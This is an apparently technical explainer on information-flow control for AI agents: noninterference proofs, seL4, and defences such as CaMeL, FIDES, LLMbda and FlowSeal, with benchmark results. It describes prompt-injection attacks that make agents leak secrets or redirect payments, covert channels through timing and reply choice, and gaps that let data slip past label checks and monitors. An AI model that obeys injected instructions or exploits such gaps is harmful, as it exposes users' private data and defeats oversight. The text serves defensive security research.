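Timing-sensitive noninterference treats the time of each output as visible to the observer. Without it, a proof doesn't rule out leaks through response time, such as when an assistant takes longer to answer because the account has many transactions. Dongol's agent, for example, passes a test until the attacker can see the time of each step. If the sender of the five mails could also tell a quick reply from a slow one, each reply would have sixteen distinguishable forms, and four replies would be enough to get the code.

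A language model needs a further change, because it usually picks its words at random from a set of probabilities. Two runs with the same mail and the same balance can then end in different replies, so the original formula fails even if nothing leaks. Probabilistic noninterference compares how likely each observation is:

Pr[O = o | s, p] = Pr[O = o | s′, p] for every o, s, s′ and p.

A weaker version requires only that the same replies be possible for every secret. Suppose the assistant sends the Thursday time with 90% probability if the balance is high and 10% if it is low, and otherwise sends another time from the list. This meets the weaker version because the same replies are possible either way. But if the attacker initially thought high and low balances equally likely, a Thursday reply raises their estimate of the chance that the balance is high from 50% to 90%.

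Garby and colleagues needed a definition that allows for both randomness and runs that stop. They first tried comparing probabilities only among the runs that finish, but concluded that this was wrong. Their final definition compares two sets of output probabilities and requires that a single probability distribution be at least as large as both for every output. For example, suppose the harness stops 10% of runs whatever the balance is. With a high balance, the assistant sends the Thursday time in 50% of runs and the Friday time in 40%, and with a low balance it does the reverse. A distribution with 50% for each time meets the requirement, so the definition accepts this assistant even though the balance changes the probability of each reply by ten percentage points. They prove that the difference between the two sets can't exceed the average probability of a run not finishing, so the sets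 must be equal if every run finishes. Anyone relying on such a guarantee therefore needs to know how often the harness stops a run.

### Why testing cannot establish it

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the balance affects how often the assistant offers Thursday. They choose two balances and one mail, and run the assistant many times with each. To detect a change from 50% to 51%, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, the number of runs they need for each balance is

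n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,000.

That is 78,000 runs for one pair of balances and one mail. Detecting a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. To test all 10,000 codes against one mail at this precision, the tester would need about 390 million runs, and more to allow for the false alarms that so many comparisons produce. If the tester found no difference, the result would only limit how large the difference could be, without showing that the distributions are equal.

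An attacker also needs many attempts to detect a small difference, so a one-point difference is of little use to someone who can send only a few mails. Large differences are dangerous, but a tester who has the right mail can usually find one in a few dozen runs. Guessing that mail is harder. The balance may have no measurable effect on the answer to an ordinary meeting request, yet completely determine the answer to a mail that asks for the third time whether the user is rich.

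A tester who controls the model's random numbers can use the same ones in both runs. One pair of runs then shows whether the replies differ for that mail, those balances and those random numbers. If the replies agree for every choice of random numbers, the two distributions must be equal. Reusing the random numbers saves many runs, but the results still don't cover any untested mail.

### seL4

The best precedent for a full proof is the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and passes messages between them. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported what they believed was the first machine-checked proof of information-flow security to cover the actual code of a general-purpose kernel, 8,830 lines of C. The proof assumes that every program on the machine is hostile, works with the others, and knows the kernel's code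 and configuration.

The programs run in separate partitions, and a policy sets which partition may send information to which. Murray and colleagues compare two states that look the same to one partition, to every partition that may influence it, and to the scheduler (the component that decides which partition runs next). They prove that the two states still look the same to that partition after any number of steps. They chose this form over Goguen and Meseguer's, which deletes steps of other partitions. Deleting steps would make no sense for seL4 because it runs the partitions on a fixed timetable, so the proof needs to hide what a partition contains but not the fact that it has run.

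The work built on an earlier proof that the kernel's C code follows a formal description. That proof took about 25 person-years. Murray and colleagues then spent about 51 person-months over 21 months on information flow and wrote 27,756 lines of proof. Only about half of that time went on the security proof itself. Another 23 person-months went on removing choices that the formal description had left open. If a program could observe the result of such a choice, a correct implementation might have used a secret to make it, as with the choice among free times.

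The proof exposed leaks that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that deletes its own reference could learn whether another partition still holds one. The team left the code unchanged and required whoever configures the system to keep a spare copy of every such reference where no program can delete it. They proved that this closes the leak. As a result, channels between partitions must stay in place as long as the system runs. The proof also requires that devices don't access memory directly and that only the timer can interrupt the processor, so programs must repeatedly check other devices for new data.

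The remaining assumptions have changed since 2013. The recent figures below come from seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Outside the proof | 2013 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Assumed correct | An automatic tool checks its output on some processors |
| Assembly code | About 450 lines | About 340 lines on Arm |
| Start-up code | Assumed correct | About 1,200 lines, assumed correct |
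| Devices that access memory directly | Not allowed | Absent, or assumed to behave |
| Hardware | Assumed correct | Assumed correct |
| Timing | Not covered | Not covered |

The foundation says that information-flow proofs in general "can never be absolute", because each covers only the channels in its hardware model.

In 2026, several faults turned up in parts of seL4 that its proofs assume are correct. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* describes one that could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. It affected verified configurations too, because the proofs assume that the kernel manages the processor's cache correctly. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0 fixed further problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs don't cover, several of which Anthropic had reported. The page also announced a completed confidentiality proof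 for 64-bit Arm processors.

The hardware assumption can also fail. In *Sockeye*, Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues (2025) formally described the ThunderX-1 server chip from its manual and used a solver to search for attacks. The chip is supposed to keep part of its memory out of reach of less trusted software. The solver found that such software could change the setting that protects this memory and then overwrite the memory, so a proof that assumed the protection worked would not have held on this chip. The current vendor confirmed the flaw, found it in its newer processors too, and issued a fix.

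Timing is the largest gap. A program can send a signal by using a lot of the processor's cache, because the next program then runs more slowly. To prevent this, the kernel must either divide each shared part of the hardware between the partitions, or reset it and start the next partition at a fixed time. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the processors his group studied lacked some of the instructions this requires. A research processor now has them, but the proof that seL4 can use them to stop timing leaks is still in progress.

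Sison also points out that programmers rely on the behaviour that seL4's manual describes, but nobody has yet fully proved that the kernel's formal description matches the manual. Anyone verifying the mail assistant's harness on top of seL4 would also need that proof.

### The step that a language model blocks

Suppose the builders run the mail assistant on seL4 and try to prove by unwinding that its replies don't depend on the account balance. They take two states that look the same to Dana, one with a balance of £200 and the other with £9,000, and check each step in turn. Fetching an email, parsing a tool call and checking a recipient all pass, because the code shows which data each step uses. Murray and colleagues reasoned about most of seL4's system calls in this way.

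The harness then calls the model with text that contains the balance, because the user asked about a payment earlier in the conversation. For step consistency, the builders must prove that the model's replies have the same distribution whether that balance is £200 or £9,000, for every email that Dana or anyone else could write.

Nobody knows how to prove this. A line of code specifies the variables it reads, but a language model computes its output from the whole text, and its billions of parameters don't show which parts of the text won't affect the output. Researchers can change the balance and measure the effect on particular mails, but such tests don't prove the claim for all mails. The claim is probably false anyway, because even an irrelevant change to the text usually shifts the model's probabilities a little.

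The step is valid if the two texts are identical, because the same text gives the same distribution of replies as long as the service that runs the model keeps nothing from other conversations. The builders then only have to prove that nothing secret got into the text, which they can do from the harness's code without knowing anything about the model.

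## Information-flow control for AI agents

The unwinding proof failed at the model because nobody can say which parts of a text won't affect the model's output. Information-flow control for agents avoids this problem by assuming that every part does. The harness labels each piece of text as it enters the conversation, gives the model's output the combined labels of everything the model received, and checks those labels before each tool call. This doesn't require knowing how the model works, but the label checks soon block most of what a mail assistant is meant to do. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that try to recover the lost usefulness, and the extent of what they have proved about each system varies widely.

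### Labelling the output of a black box

A label has an integrity part, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a secrecy part, which is either "public" or "secret", or a list of the people allowed to read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of secrecy label for FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. When the harness combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece was untrusted, and only people allowed to read every piece may read the result.

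Suppose the user has asked about a payment and then asks the assistant to answer Dana, all in one conversation:

| Text in the conversation | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's requests | Trusted | Everyone |
| Dana's mail | Untrusted | The user and Dana |
| The account records | Trusted | The user |
| The model's next output | Untrusted | The user |

Suppose the sending tool requires a recipient from a trusted source and a text that the recipient may read. The harness then refuses to send the reply to Dana because the model chose the recipient after reading untrusted text, and because the reply could depend on the account records, which Dana may not read. Refusing is safe regardless of how the model works internally, but the harness also blocks replies that have nothing to do with the account.

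Labels spread with each step because the model's output joins the conversation, and later outputs and summaries of the conversation inherit its label. The flag u in the no-send rule is in effect the integrity label of the whole conversation, and it never goes back to 0. With a single conversation and no exceptions, a mail assistant that has read one stranger's mail can do little more than talk to its user.

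### Separate conversations and a quarantined model

Builders can limit the spread of untrusted text by keeping it in a separate conversation. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and makes the tool calls without ever reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the privileged model sees only the variables' names. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits the pattern with keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context, so that more tool calls remain permissible.

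If the user asks the assistant to confirm to dana@example.com what she wants, the privileged model can write the whole plan from the request:

```
mail = read_mail(sender="dana@example.com")
summary = quarantined("In one sentence, what does the sender want?", mail)
send(to="dana@example.com", text=summary)
```

The recipient is trusted because it comes from the user. The summary is untrusted, but Dana may read it, since the quarantined model received only her mail and a public question. The harness therefore allows the call it refused before. Hidden instructions in the mail could still produce a false summary, but they can't change the recipient or add a step that looks up the account.

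This works because the same three steps suit any email. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it regardless of the data. Their example of a task that isn't data-independent is a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. To do such a task, a planner has to look inside its variables, and it then takes on their labels.

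### CaMeL

In CaMeL (2025), the privileged model writes its plan as a Python program. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with a "capability", which records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against the tool's policy. The program can contain conditions and loops, so it can handle some tasks in which later steps depend on the data. For example, it can use the quarantined model to check whether an email is a meeting request and reply only if it is.

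Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, with OpenAI's o3 as its model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but Garby and colleagues note that the evaluation recorded two successful attacks that CaMeL's creators don't count. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker wrote. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews, and the quotation happened to match the text that AgentDojo's check searches for.

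CaMeL has no proof that its tags are always correct. Its creators call formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work, and for now the interpreter's Python code is the only exact definition of CaMeL's rules. Leaks can go unnoticed in that code, as did the two that Garby and colleagues found (see the previous section).

CaMeL does catch the simplest implicit flow. If a program sends a message inside a branch that depends on the balance, the interpreter treats the send as secret and blocks it. It misses the first leak because it never labels a variable when the program skips its assignment.

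The second leak lies outside the interpreter. When a plan fails, ordinary Python code starts another attempt with clean labels, even though the new attempt depends on the error from the last one. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the leak, but an attacker can still tell whether a policy stopped each attempt.

Garby and colleagues found another gap in text templates, where inserting an untrusted value produced text that CaMeL counted as trusted. All three flaws occur in code that passes information on without its label. A guarantee about labels therefore covers only the code that tracks them. Someone judging a similar product should check its error handling, retries and long-term memory closely, because programmers may not think of a failure or a saved note as data.

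### FIDES

FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing the results of the last one. It labels every message, tool call and result. If a result would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other results stay visible to the model.

When the next step depends on a hidden value, the model can ask a quarantined model a question whose answer must fit a fixed format. The mail assistant might ask which of the eight meeting times Dana prefers. Whatever Dana writes, the answer can only be one of eight values, which is three bits of information, and builders can decide to accept that much outside influence. FIDES includes the answer's type in the answer's label so that a policy can make such exceptions. According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES's own evaluation was run with this option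 switched off.

FIDES comes with a noninterference theorem, but it covers only one agent loop with a fixed structure, though the tools can vary. The theorem also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same text, whereas deployed models usually sample their output randomly.

For secrets, the guarantee is explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It requires that a run's outputs stay the same if we keep the steps the run took and change only the secret data flowing through them. It doesn't limit what an observer can learn from which steps the run took. A program that copies the balance into an email violates explicit secrecy. A program that sends the fixed text "Thursday at 10:00" only when the balance is above £1,000 satisfies it, because the steps that send the text produce the same output for any balance.

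Costa and colleagues argue that explicit secrecy and ordinary safety rules are together enough to stop most practical prompt injections. Many injections do try to get a secret copied into a message. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as when a model's reply is a program, because control flow can then leak data efficiently. This objection probably matters less for FIDES, whose model makes one call at a time, than for an agent that runs code the model has written.

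With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that Costa and colleagues counted. They excluded two injections as outside the policies' scope, including one involving hotel reviews. With policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES, so hiding data in variables is not a defence by itself.

The variables help the agent complete tasks under strict policies. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when GPT-4o was the model and 16% more with o1, a later reasoning model. With the policies off, FIDES's added mechanisms reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. Models that reason better seem to handle data hidden from them better, which suggests that this loss will shrink.

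The guarantee assumes that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trusted and public, and that every other source is labelled correctly. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. If a builder adds a tool that reads web pages and forgets to label its results, the checks still run but treat those results as trusted, so they no longer provide protection. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but a forgotten label would then cause the system to refuse calls.

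### LLMbda's theorems

LLMbda is a small programming language for writing agents, and its interpreter is the harness that calls the model. The language has built-in operations for adding a message to the current conversation, asking for a reply, making a temporary copy of the conversation, and clearing it. A program can therefore quarantine a model in a few lines by copying the conversation, clearing the copy, asking the question there, and returning the answer with its label. The interpreter doesn't fix this arrangement, so builders can set up isolation differently for each agent.

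The conversation carries the combined label of everything sent to it. If the model replies with code, the interpreter runs that code under the conversation's label, so its results can't be labeled more trusted or less secret than the conversation. LLMbda's rule against changing public data inside a secret branch also applies to conversations, because the model's later answers could reveal whether a message had been added.

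The main theorem covers every program in the language that makes no deliberate exceptions, including agents that write and run their own code. If two starting states differ only in data the observer's label doesn't allow them to see, the probabilities of what the observer sees are compatible in the sense defined in the previous section, which allows for runs that don't finish. Garby and colleagues assume nothing about how the model behaves or what its replies contain, so the theorem holds even if an attacker controls every word the model outputs.

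The proof uses an imaginary second interpreter, which skips a computation as soon as its label goes beyond what the observer may see and substitutes an empty value. For two states that look the same to the observer, the second interpreter gives identical probabilities, because it never uses the data in which they differ. It also finishes at least as often as the real one, since it skips computations that might get stuck or run forever. Each visible outcome is therefore at least as probable under the second interpreter as under the real one. The second interpreter thus gives the single distribution that the definition requires, one at least as large as the real distributions from both states.

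Another theorem covers programs that use endorsement, the command that marks untrusted data as trusted. The integrity guarantee doesn't hold for these programs, because endorsement deliberately changes what counts as trusted. Secret data still can't influence public outputs, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses, with the same exception for runs that don't finish. Endorsement also has no effect in code that carries an untrusted label, so an attacker can't get text accepted as trusted just by having the model write the command after reading a hostile email.

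Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter and checked all the theorems in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. They also proved that the interpreter's outcomes have the probabilities the theorems describe, provided each reply is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the conversation. A service that remembered earlier conversations would break this assumption.

The proof doesn't cover the network request to the model, which it represents as an unknown function that returns text. The theorems also treat all tools and data as part of the program. A builder who connects real tools and data must write the connecting code and label the sources correctly. The interpreter, like FIDES, treats unlabelled data as trusted. For their tests on AgentDojo, Garby and colleagues used a layer of Python, which the Lean proof doesn't cover, to convert the simulated bank account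 into an LLMbda program and write the results back.

### The banking results

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It plans in code before it sees any real data, as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, it can't retry a failed plan, because the error would carry an untrusted label into the next attempt. It first tries out plans on a mock account, in which payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. Then it writes a final plan, which runs once on the real data. In that run, the payment tool accepts a recipient only if the recipient's label is trusted. The model may include endorsements in its plan.

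The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack present. Each agent tried each task three times.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 | Qwen3.7-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% | not tested |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% | not tested |

Randori with its checks on did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off, and roughly twice as well as CaMeL with them on. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, which gives each percentage a margin of error of around 20 points or more either way. Part of the advantage may also come from less strict checks on payments, since Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, in a slightly looser form. The theorems have no bearing on the choice of policies. CaMeL's 37.5% is far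 below its 77% for AgentDojo as a whole, but the two figures come from different models and sets of tasks.

Strict policies seem to reduce task completion in other systems too. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies in Haskell. With its policies on, TypeGuard completed 8 of 21 Slack tasks, down from 15, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of the tasks require information flows that no secure policy would allow.

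Randori resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. A later section covers how much confidence such a count justifies. Most of those runs didn't test the labels. AgentDojo's banking tasks and attacks form 144 pairs, and in 97 of them the attack requires a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. For example, if the user wants a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment for an attacker to redirect. Only the other 47 pairs, which account for 423 of the runs, depended on the label checks.

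Planning ahead can fail even in the supposedly easy pairs. One task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In two runs with policy checks off, CaMeL's privileged model, which had never read the file, wrote a plan that translated the file's instructions into the matching tool call. Whoever wrote the file could therefore choose among the tools in the plan.

### Why two attacks succeeded

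Both successful attacks on Randori were runs of the same pair, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's plan extracted the payment details from the file, endorsed them and made the payment, without the attacker altering the plan or bypassing a check.

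Neither theorem rules this out, because the main one doesn't apply to a plan with endorsements and the other protects only secrets. Without endorsement, the harness would have blocked the payment, but it would also have blocked the genuine bill, because both requests come from the same untrusted file. Some tasks then become impossible, which is why Randori's completion rate fell by 10 to 13 percentage points when Garby and colleagues removed the endorsement command. A label records where an account number came from, so it can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same place. The payment that CaMeL left out of its count was the same kind of case, since the user had delegated the decision to whoever wrote the file.

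### FlowSeal

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a language model decides on the exceptions as the agent runs. Their system, FlowSeal, protects personal records from people who write to the agent and ask for them. The threat model excludes prompt injection. Instead, attackers make the disclosure look like ordinary work, for example by asking the agent to contribute to a shared document. They can also learn from what the agent doesn't say. If it corrects a list of true and false statements about someone, they can infer that the statements it leaves unchanged are true.

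FlowSeal registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. An interceptor, which is code outside the agent's model, tracks which records the agent has read and examines every call that writes or shares something. It lets data go to approved recipients and stops data from going to known bad ones. For any other recipient, it passes the relevant records and the proposed text to a separate language model, the content checker, which answers only "safe" or "blocked".

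Under the accompanying theorem, nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". The theorem covers the code around the checker and does not limit how often the checker errs. The checker never receives the attacker's conversation, which makes it harder to mislead, though the proposed text may still contain the attacker's words. It also checks each message separately, so, as Shim and colleagues acknowledge, someone might split one fact across several messages that each look harmless.

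They tested FlowSeal on 105 scenarios, three times each, mainly with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. When attackers presented their requests as shared work, an earlier defence consisting of detailed instructions to the model leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items, and FlowSeal leaked 0.5%. For leaks through what the agent leaves in place, the figures were 75.6% and 2.3%. Shim and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of FlowSeal at a time:

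| Version | Items leaked to shared-work requests | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No privacy instructions for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The last row shows that with labels alone, the agent couldn't complete any harmless task in these scenarios, because every recipient was unknown and no owner answered a request for consent. The checker restored most of the usefulness, but the low leak rate then depended on the checker's decisions. Shim and colleagues describe the instructions to the agent as a convenience that security doesn't depend on, but leakage rose to 8.8% without those instructions. The evaluation used a language model to identify leaks, so a difference as small as 0.5% versus 1.3% may mean little.

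Completing harmless tasks is also an easy test of usefulness, because none of the tasks required a sensitive record. In another test, the requests were legitimate and the owner consented whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal's agent shared only 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences tested, mostly because it asked for consent less often.

Shim and colleagues didn't compare FlowSeal with FIDES. They argue that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model and would therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks. But in Costa and colleagues' account, a separate policy engine checks the labels and the model can't overrule it. FIDES might well resist these requests if the records were labeled correctly, but it would probably also refuse many of the harmless replies that FlowSeal's checker allows.

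## Choosing which influence and disclosure to allow

Even if the builders could prove noninterference for the whole mail assistant, including its model, they wouldn't want the assistant to satisfy it. Noninterference for integrity can't hold for the assistant's replies, because a stranger's meeting request should influence them. The replies should also depend on the user's private calendar. If the calendar counts as secret, the formula O(s, p) = O(s′, p) requires the stranger to receive the same reply whether the user is free on Thursday or only on Friday. The assistant could then offer a fixed time without checking whether the user is free, or send nothing.

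An assistant that never reads or sends anything satisfies noninterference. The earlier examples allowed a useful assistant only because they listed the calendar as a public input, which amounts to deciding that anyone who writes in may learn when the user is free. Many ordinary programs need such decisions too. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) gives the example of a password check, where even a refused login reveals that the guess was wrong.

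Builders can write exceptions to noninterference into a policy, let the user decide them, limit how much information gets out, or compare the assistant with a version of itself that ignores injected instructions.

### Release policies

Declassification releases a secret on purpose. Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They suggest that the same four questions apply to endorsement.

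A policy about what to release can name a function d of the secrets and require

O(s, p) = O(s′, p) whenever d(s) = d(s′).

For the mail assistant, s now includes both the calendar and the account records, and d(s) could be the first of the eight times at which the user is free. Two states with the same first free time must lead to the same reply, even if the account balances differ. If d is constant, the formula reduces to noninterference.

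Such a policy can fail because it doesn't limit who chooses which information is released. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log four digits of a card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits asks for different ones each time and collects the whole number. The mail assistant has the same weakness if its policy lets it tell senders whether the user is free at a time they choose. Someone who asks about every half hour of the week learns all the times the user is free that week.

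The formula also doesn't account for how hard it is to compute one value from another. Suppose a policy releases a scrambled form of a password (a hash), and no two passwords have the same hash. A program that sends out the password then satisfies the formula, because the hash uniquely determines the password. But in practice, working out a good password from its hash could take years.

Policies about who controls a release deal with the card-number attack. The best-known is robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who can interfere with the system learns no more than one who only watches. This is too strict for the mail assistant, since a stranger who sends a meeting request learns a free time that an observer wouldn't. Dongol points out that builders would have to endorse the test of whether a mail is a meeting request. If a language model performs that test, the endorsement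 lets a stranger influence the result with hidden instructions, much as endorsing a file let an attacker redirect Randori's payment.

A policy about where releases happen requires all releases to go through one component. In the mail assistant, this could be a small function that takes the calendar and returns a free time. The builders also have to control the function's input. If the model can pass it an invented calendar, the model can choose the busy times so that the returned time encodes the account balance.

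Policies about when information may be released set conditions, such as releasing a software key only after the customer has paid. *Assuming You Knew* (Naumann, 2026) gives a policy that lets an observer learn whether a password guess is right only while the number of guesses is below ten. Even this limit is too high if there are few possible passwords. Ten guesses have a one in a thousand chance of finding a random four-digit code, but a one in ten chance of finding a two-digit code. Some definitions of security also don't cover leaks after the last permitted release. Sabelfeld and Sands show that, under one such definition, a password checker still counts as secure if someone adds code that leaks a secret after the check.

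A builder therefore needs to answer several of these questions at once, and combining the answers correctly is hard even for specialists. A 2018 paper that Naumann co-wrote proposed a common framework for release policies, but its main proof had a significant flaw. The team announced a correction when presenting the paper. Years later, Naumann had the corrected version checked by machine, and some details of the correction turned out to be wrong too.

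Auditing the exceptions after the fact is no easier. FIDES can let an answer through because it is one of a few fixed values, but Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer inspecting a run can't tell an intended release from a leak. An answer such as "Thursday at 10:00" looks the same in both cases. LLMbda's endorsement command at least marks every exception in the program's text.

### User approval

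Approval leaves the decision to the user, who may know things that no policy contains, such as that Dana is a colleague who can be told about Thursday's dentist appointment. But the user may approve a request without reading it properly, and as the attack on the meeting times showed, the screen may not show the information they need to decide.

Builders also have to decide what a click permits. In one design, it permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. In a stricter one, it permits sending only the message on the screen. The difference is easy to overlook because the user sees the same text and button in both designs. Two of Dongol's examples, described below, show what an attacker can do with each.

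### Limits on the bits released

The fixed-reply rule limits each reply to three bits but doesn't restrict what those bits may be about. Builders can set such a limit without foreseeing every harmful message, but they have to find every way information can get out and add up how much each can reveal. If the assistant sometimes doesn't answer, silence is a ninth possible outcome, and each mail can reveal log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. Response times and visible refusals add more.

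*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) relates such a limit to the number of queries an attacker needs. If I is the average number of bits each query reveals about the attacker's target, and ε is the error rate the attacker will accept, the minimum number of queries is

N = log₂(1/ε) / I.

An attacker needs about ten bits to reach an error rate of one in a thousand, which takes at least four queries at three bits per query, or about a thousand at a hundredth of a bit. In experiments on seven language models, the number of queries closely followed this pattern. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning or its word probabilities revealed about half a bit more per query and cut the typical number of queries needed to get around a model's safety training from thousands to tens. By the formula, such a large drop is possible only if each query had previously revealed a few hundredths of a bit or less.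 Detailed error messages could similarly reveal far more than a builder's tight limit was meant to allow.

The limit also treats all bits as equally sensitive. Three bits reveal little about a long password, but a burglar needs only one bit to learn whether the user is away this week.

Some builders limit the number of messages instead, which is easier to enforce but doesn't control which messages get through. In one of Dongol's examples, the monitor allows one message per run. The model follows a hidden instruction to send a secret code before the assistant sends its planned reply, so the monitor lets the code out and blocks the reply. The limit works if the assistant sends its message before it reads any outside mail, but then it can't answer that mail.

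### Relative security

A release policy describes everything an agent may disclose. Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, covers only what a prompt injection adds. Under this approach, an agent is not insecure merely because its model obeys an injected instruction. If an assistant already gives the user's free times to anyone who asks for a meeting, a stranger gains nothing by hiding the instruction "send the user's free times" in an email.

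PlanTERS therefore compares two agents that carry out the same plan, which a trusted planner has fixed in advance. The plan can read trusted and untrusted sources, call tools, compute values, branch, and start a new model session. It also includes the work the model is meant to do, such as deciding whether an email is a meeting request. Both agents run under the same monitor, which allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content. The only difference is that the model in the real agent may obey instructions in untrusted content, while the model in the reference agent never does.

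A leak is a pair of runs, r₁ and r₂, in which the attacker sends the same content but observes different things. If the runs' secrets are σ₁ and σ₂, then

leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂) means Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂),

where Sec, Act and Obs stand for a run's secrets, the attacker's inputs and the attacker's observations. Noninterference would forbid every leak. An agent is relatively secure if, whenever it has runs with leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂), the reference agent has runs v₁ and v₂ with leak(v₁, v₂, σ₁, σ₂). Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches. The attacker must send the same mail in v₁ and v₂, but it can be a different mail from the one in r₁ and r₂.

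The idea comes from work on processors that guess which instructions come next and run them early, a behavior the Spectre attacks of 2018 exploited. In that work, a program is relatively secure if guessing leaks nothing beyond what running the instructions in order would leak.

Every verdict depends on an attacker model with three parts, the first of which is what the attacker observes. An event-level attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach them. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens. A third kind also sees which calls the monitor refuses or which sources the agent reads, for example when the agent fetches a page from the attacker's server.

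The second part is how the attacker controls the model. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions, which call each one leads to, and when the model obeys. The call can contain anything in the agent's memory, including secrets. Under this worst-case assumption, some popular defences give no protection. For example, if builders mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it, the attacker can choose a model that obeys marked text.

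The last part is what an injected instruction can do once the agent obeys it. In the simplest version, it makes a single tool call. In another, it runs a program, which can leak data without calling any tool itself. Suppose the agent's plan is to send a stranger's mail back to that stranger, and an injected program replaces the stored mail with the account number. The plan's own call then sends the number, so a monitor that blocks injected calls doesn't stop the leak. In a third version, for agents with a quarantined model, the injection can only falsify that model's answers.

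### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor that takes away certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. Under the following conditions, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan is:

- A trusted program carries out the plan, and the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Injected instructions can call only the tools that the monitor takes away, and each instruction leads to a single call.
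- No trusted input gives any of those tools back.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so neither the secrets nor the monitor's refusals affect when it obeys.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but not their timing or the refused calls.
- The run comes to an end.

The theorem extends to runs that may never end, provided the model can't keep following injected instructions forever. To cover an attacker who sees timing, builders also have to ensure that secrets don't affect which steps the plan takes.

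The proof works because the monitor silently refuses every injected call. While the real agent makes such a call, the reference agent waits, and the attacker sees no difference. Every run of the real agent therefore matches a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, untrusted content and messages. This is a closer match than the definition requires.

The no-send rule is a monitor of this kind, since its harness removes the sending tool at the first untrusted read. If the builders rewrite the mail assistant to follow a fixed plan, and injected instructions can call only the sending tool, the theorem shows that injections add no leaks. The induction proof showed only that the assistant sends nothing after reading untrusted mail. The theorem's second condition covers every tool an injection could call, including those that seem harmless. For example, a request to read a mailbox can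 leak a secret if the request contains the secret and the attacker can see the request.

This protection can also stop the agent from doing its job. Dongol models a reported attack on agents connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. A stranger posts an issue (a public bug report) containing hidden instructions, and the agent publishes data from the user's private projects in a pull request (a public proposal to change the code). Removing the pull-request tool when the agent reads the issue prevents the leak, but it also prevents the agent from proposing a fix for the bug, which may be what the user wanted.

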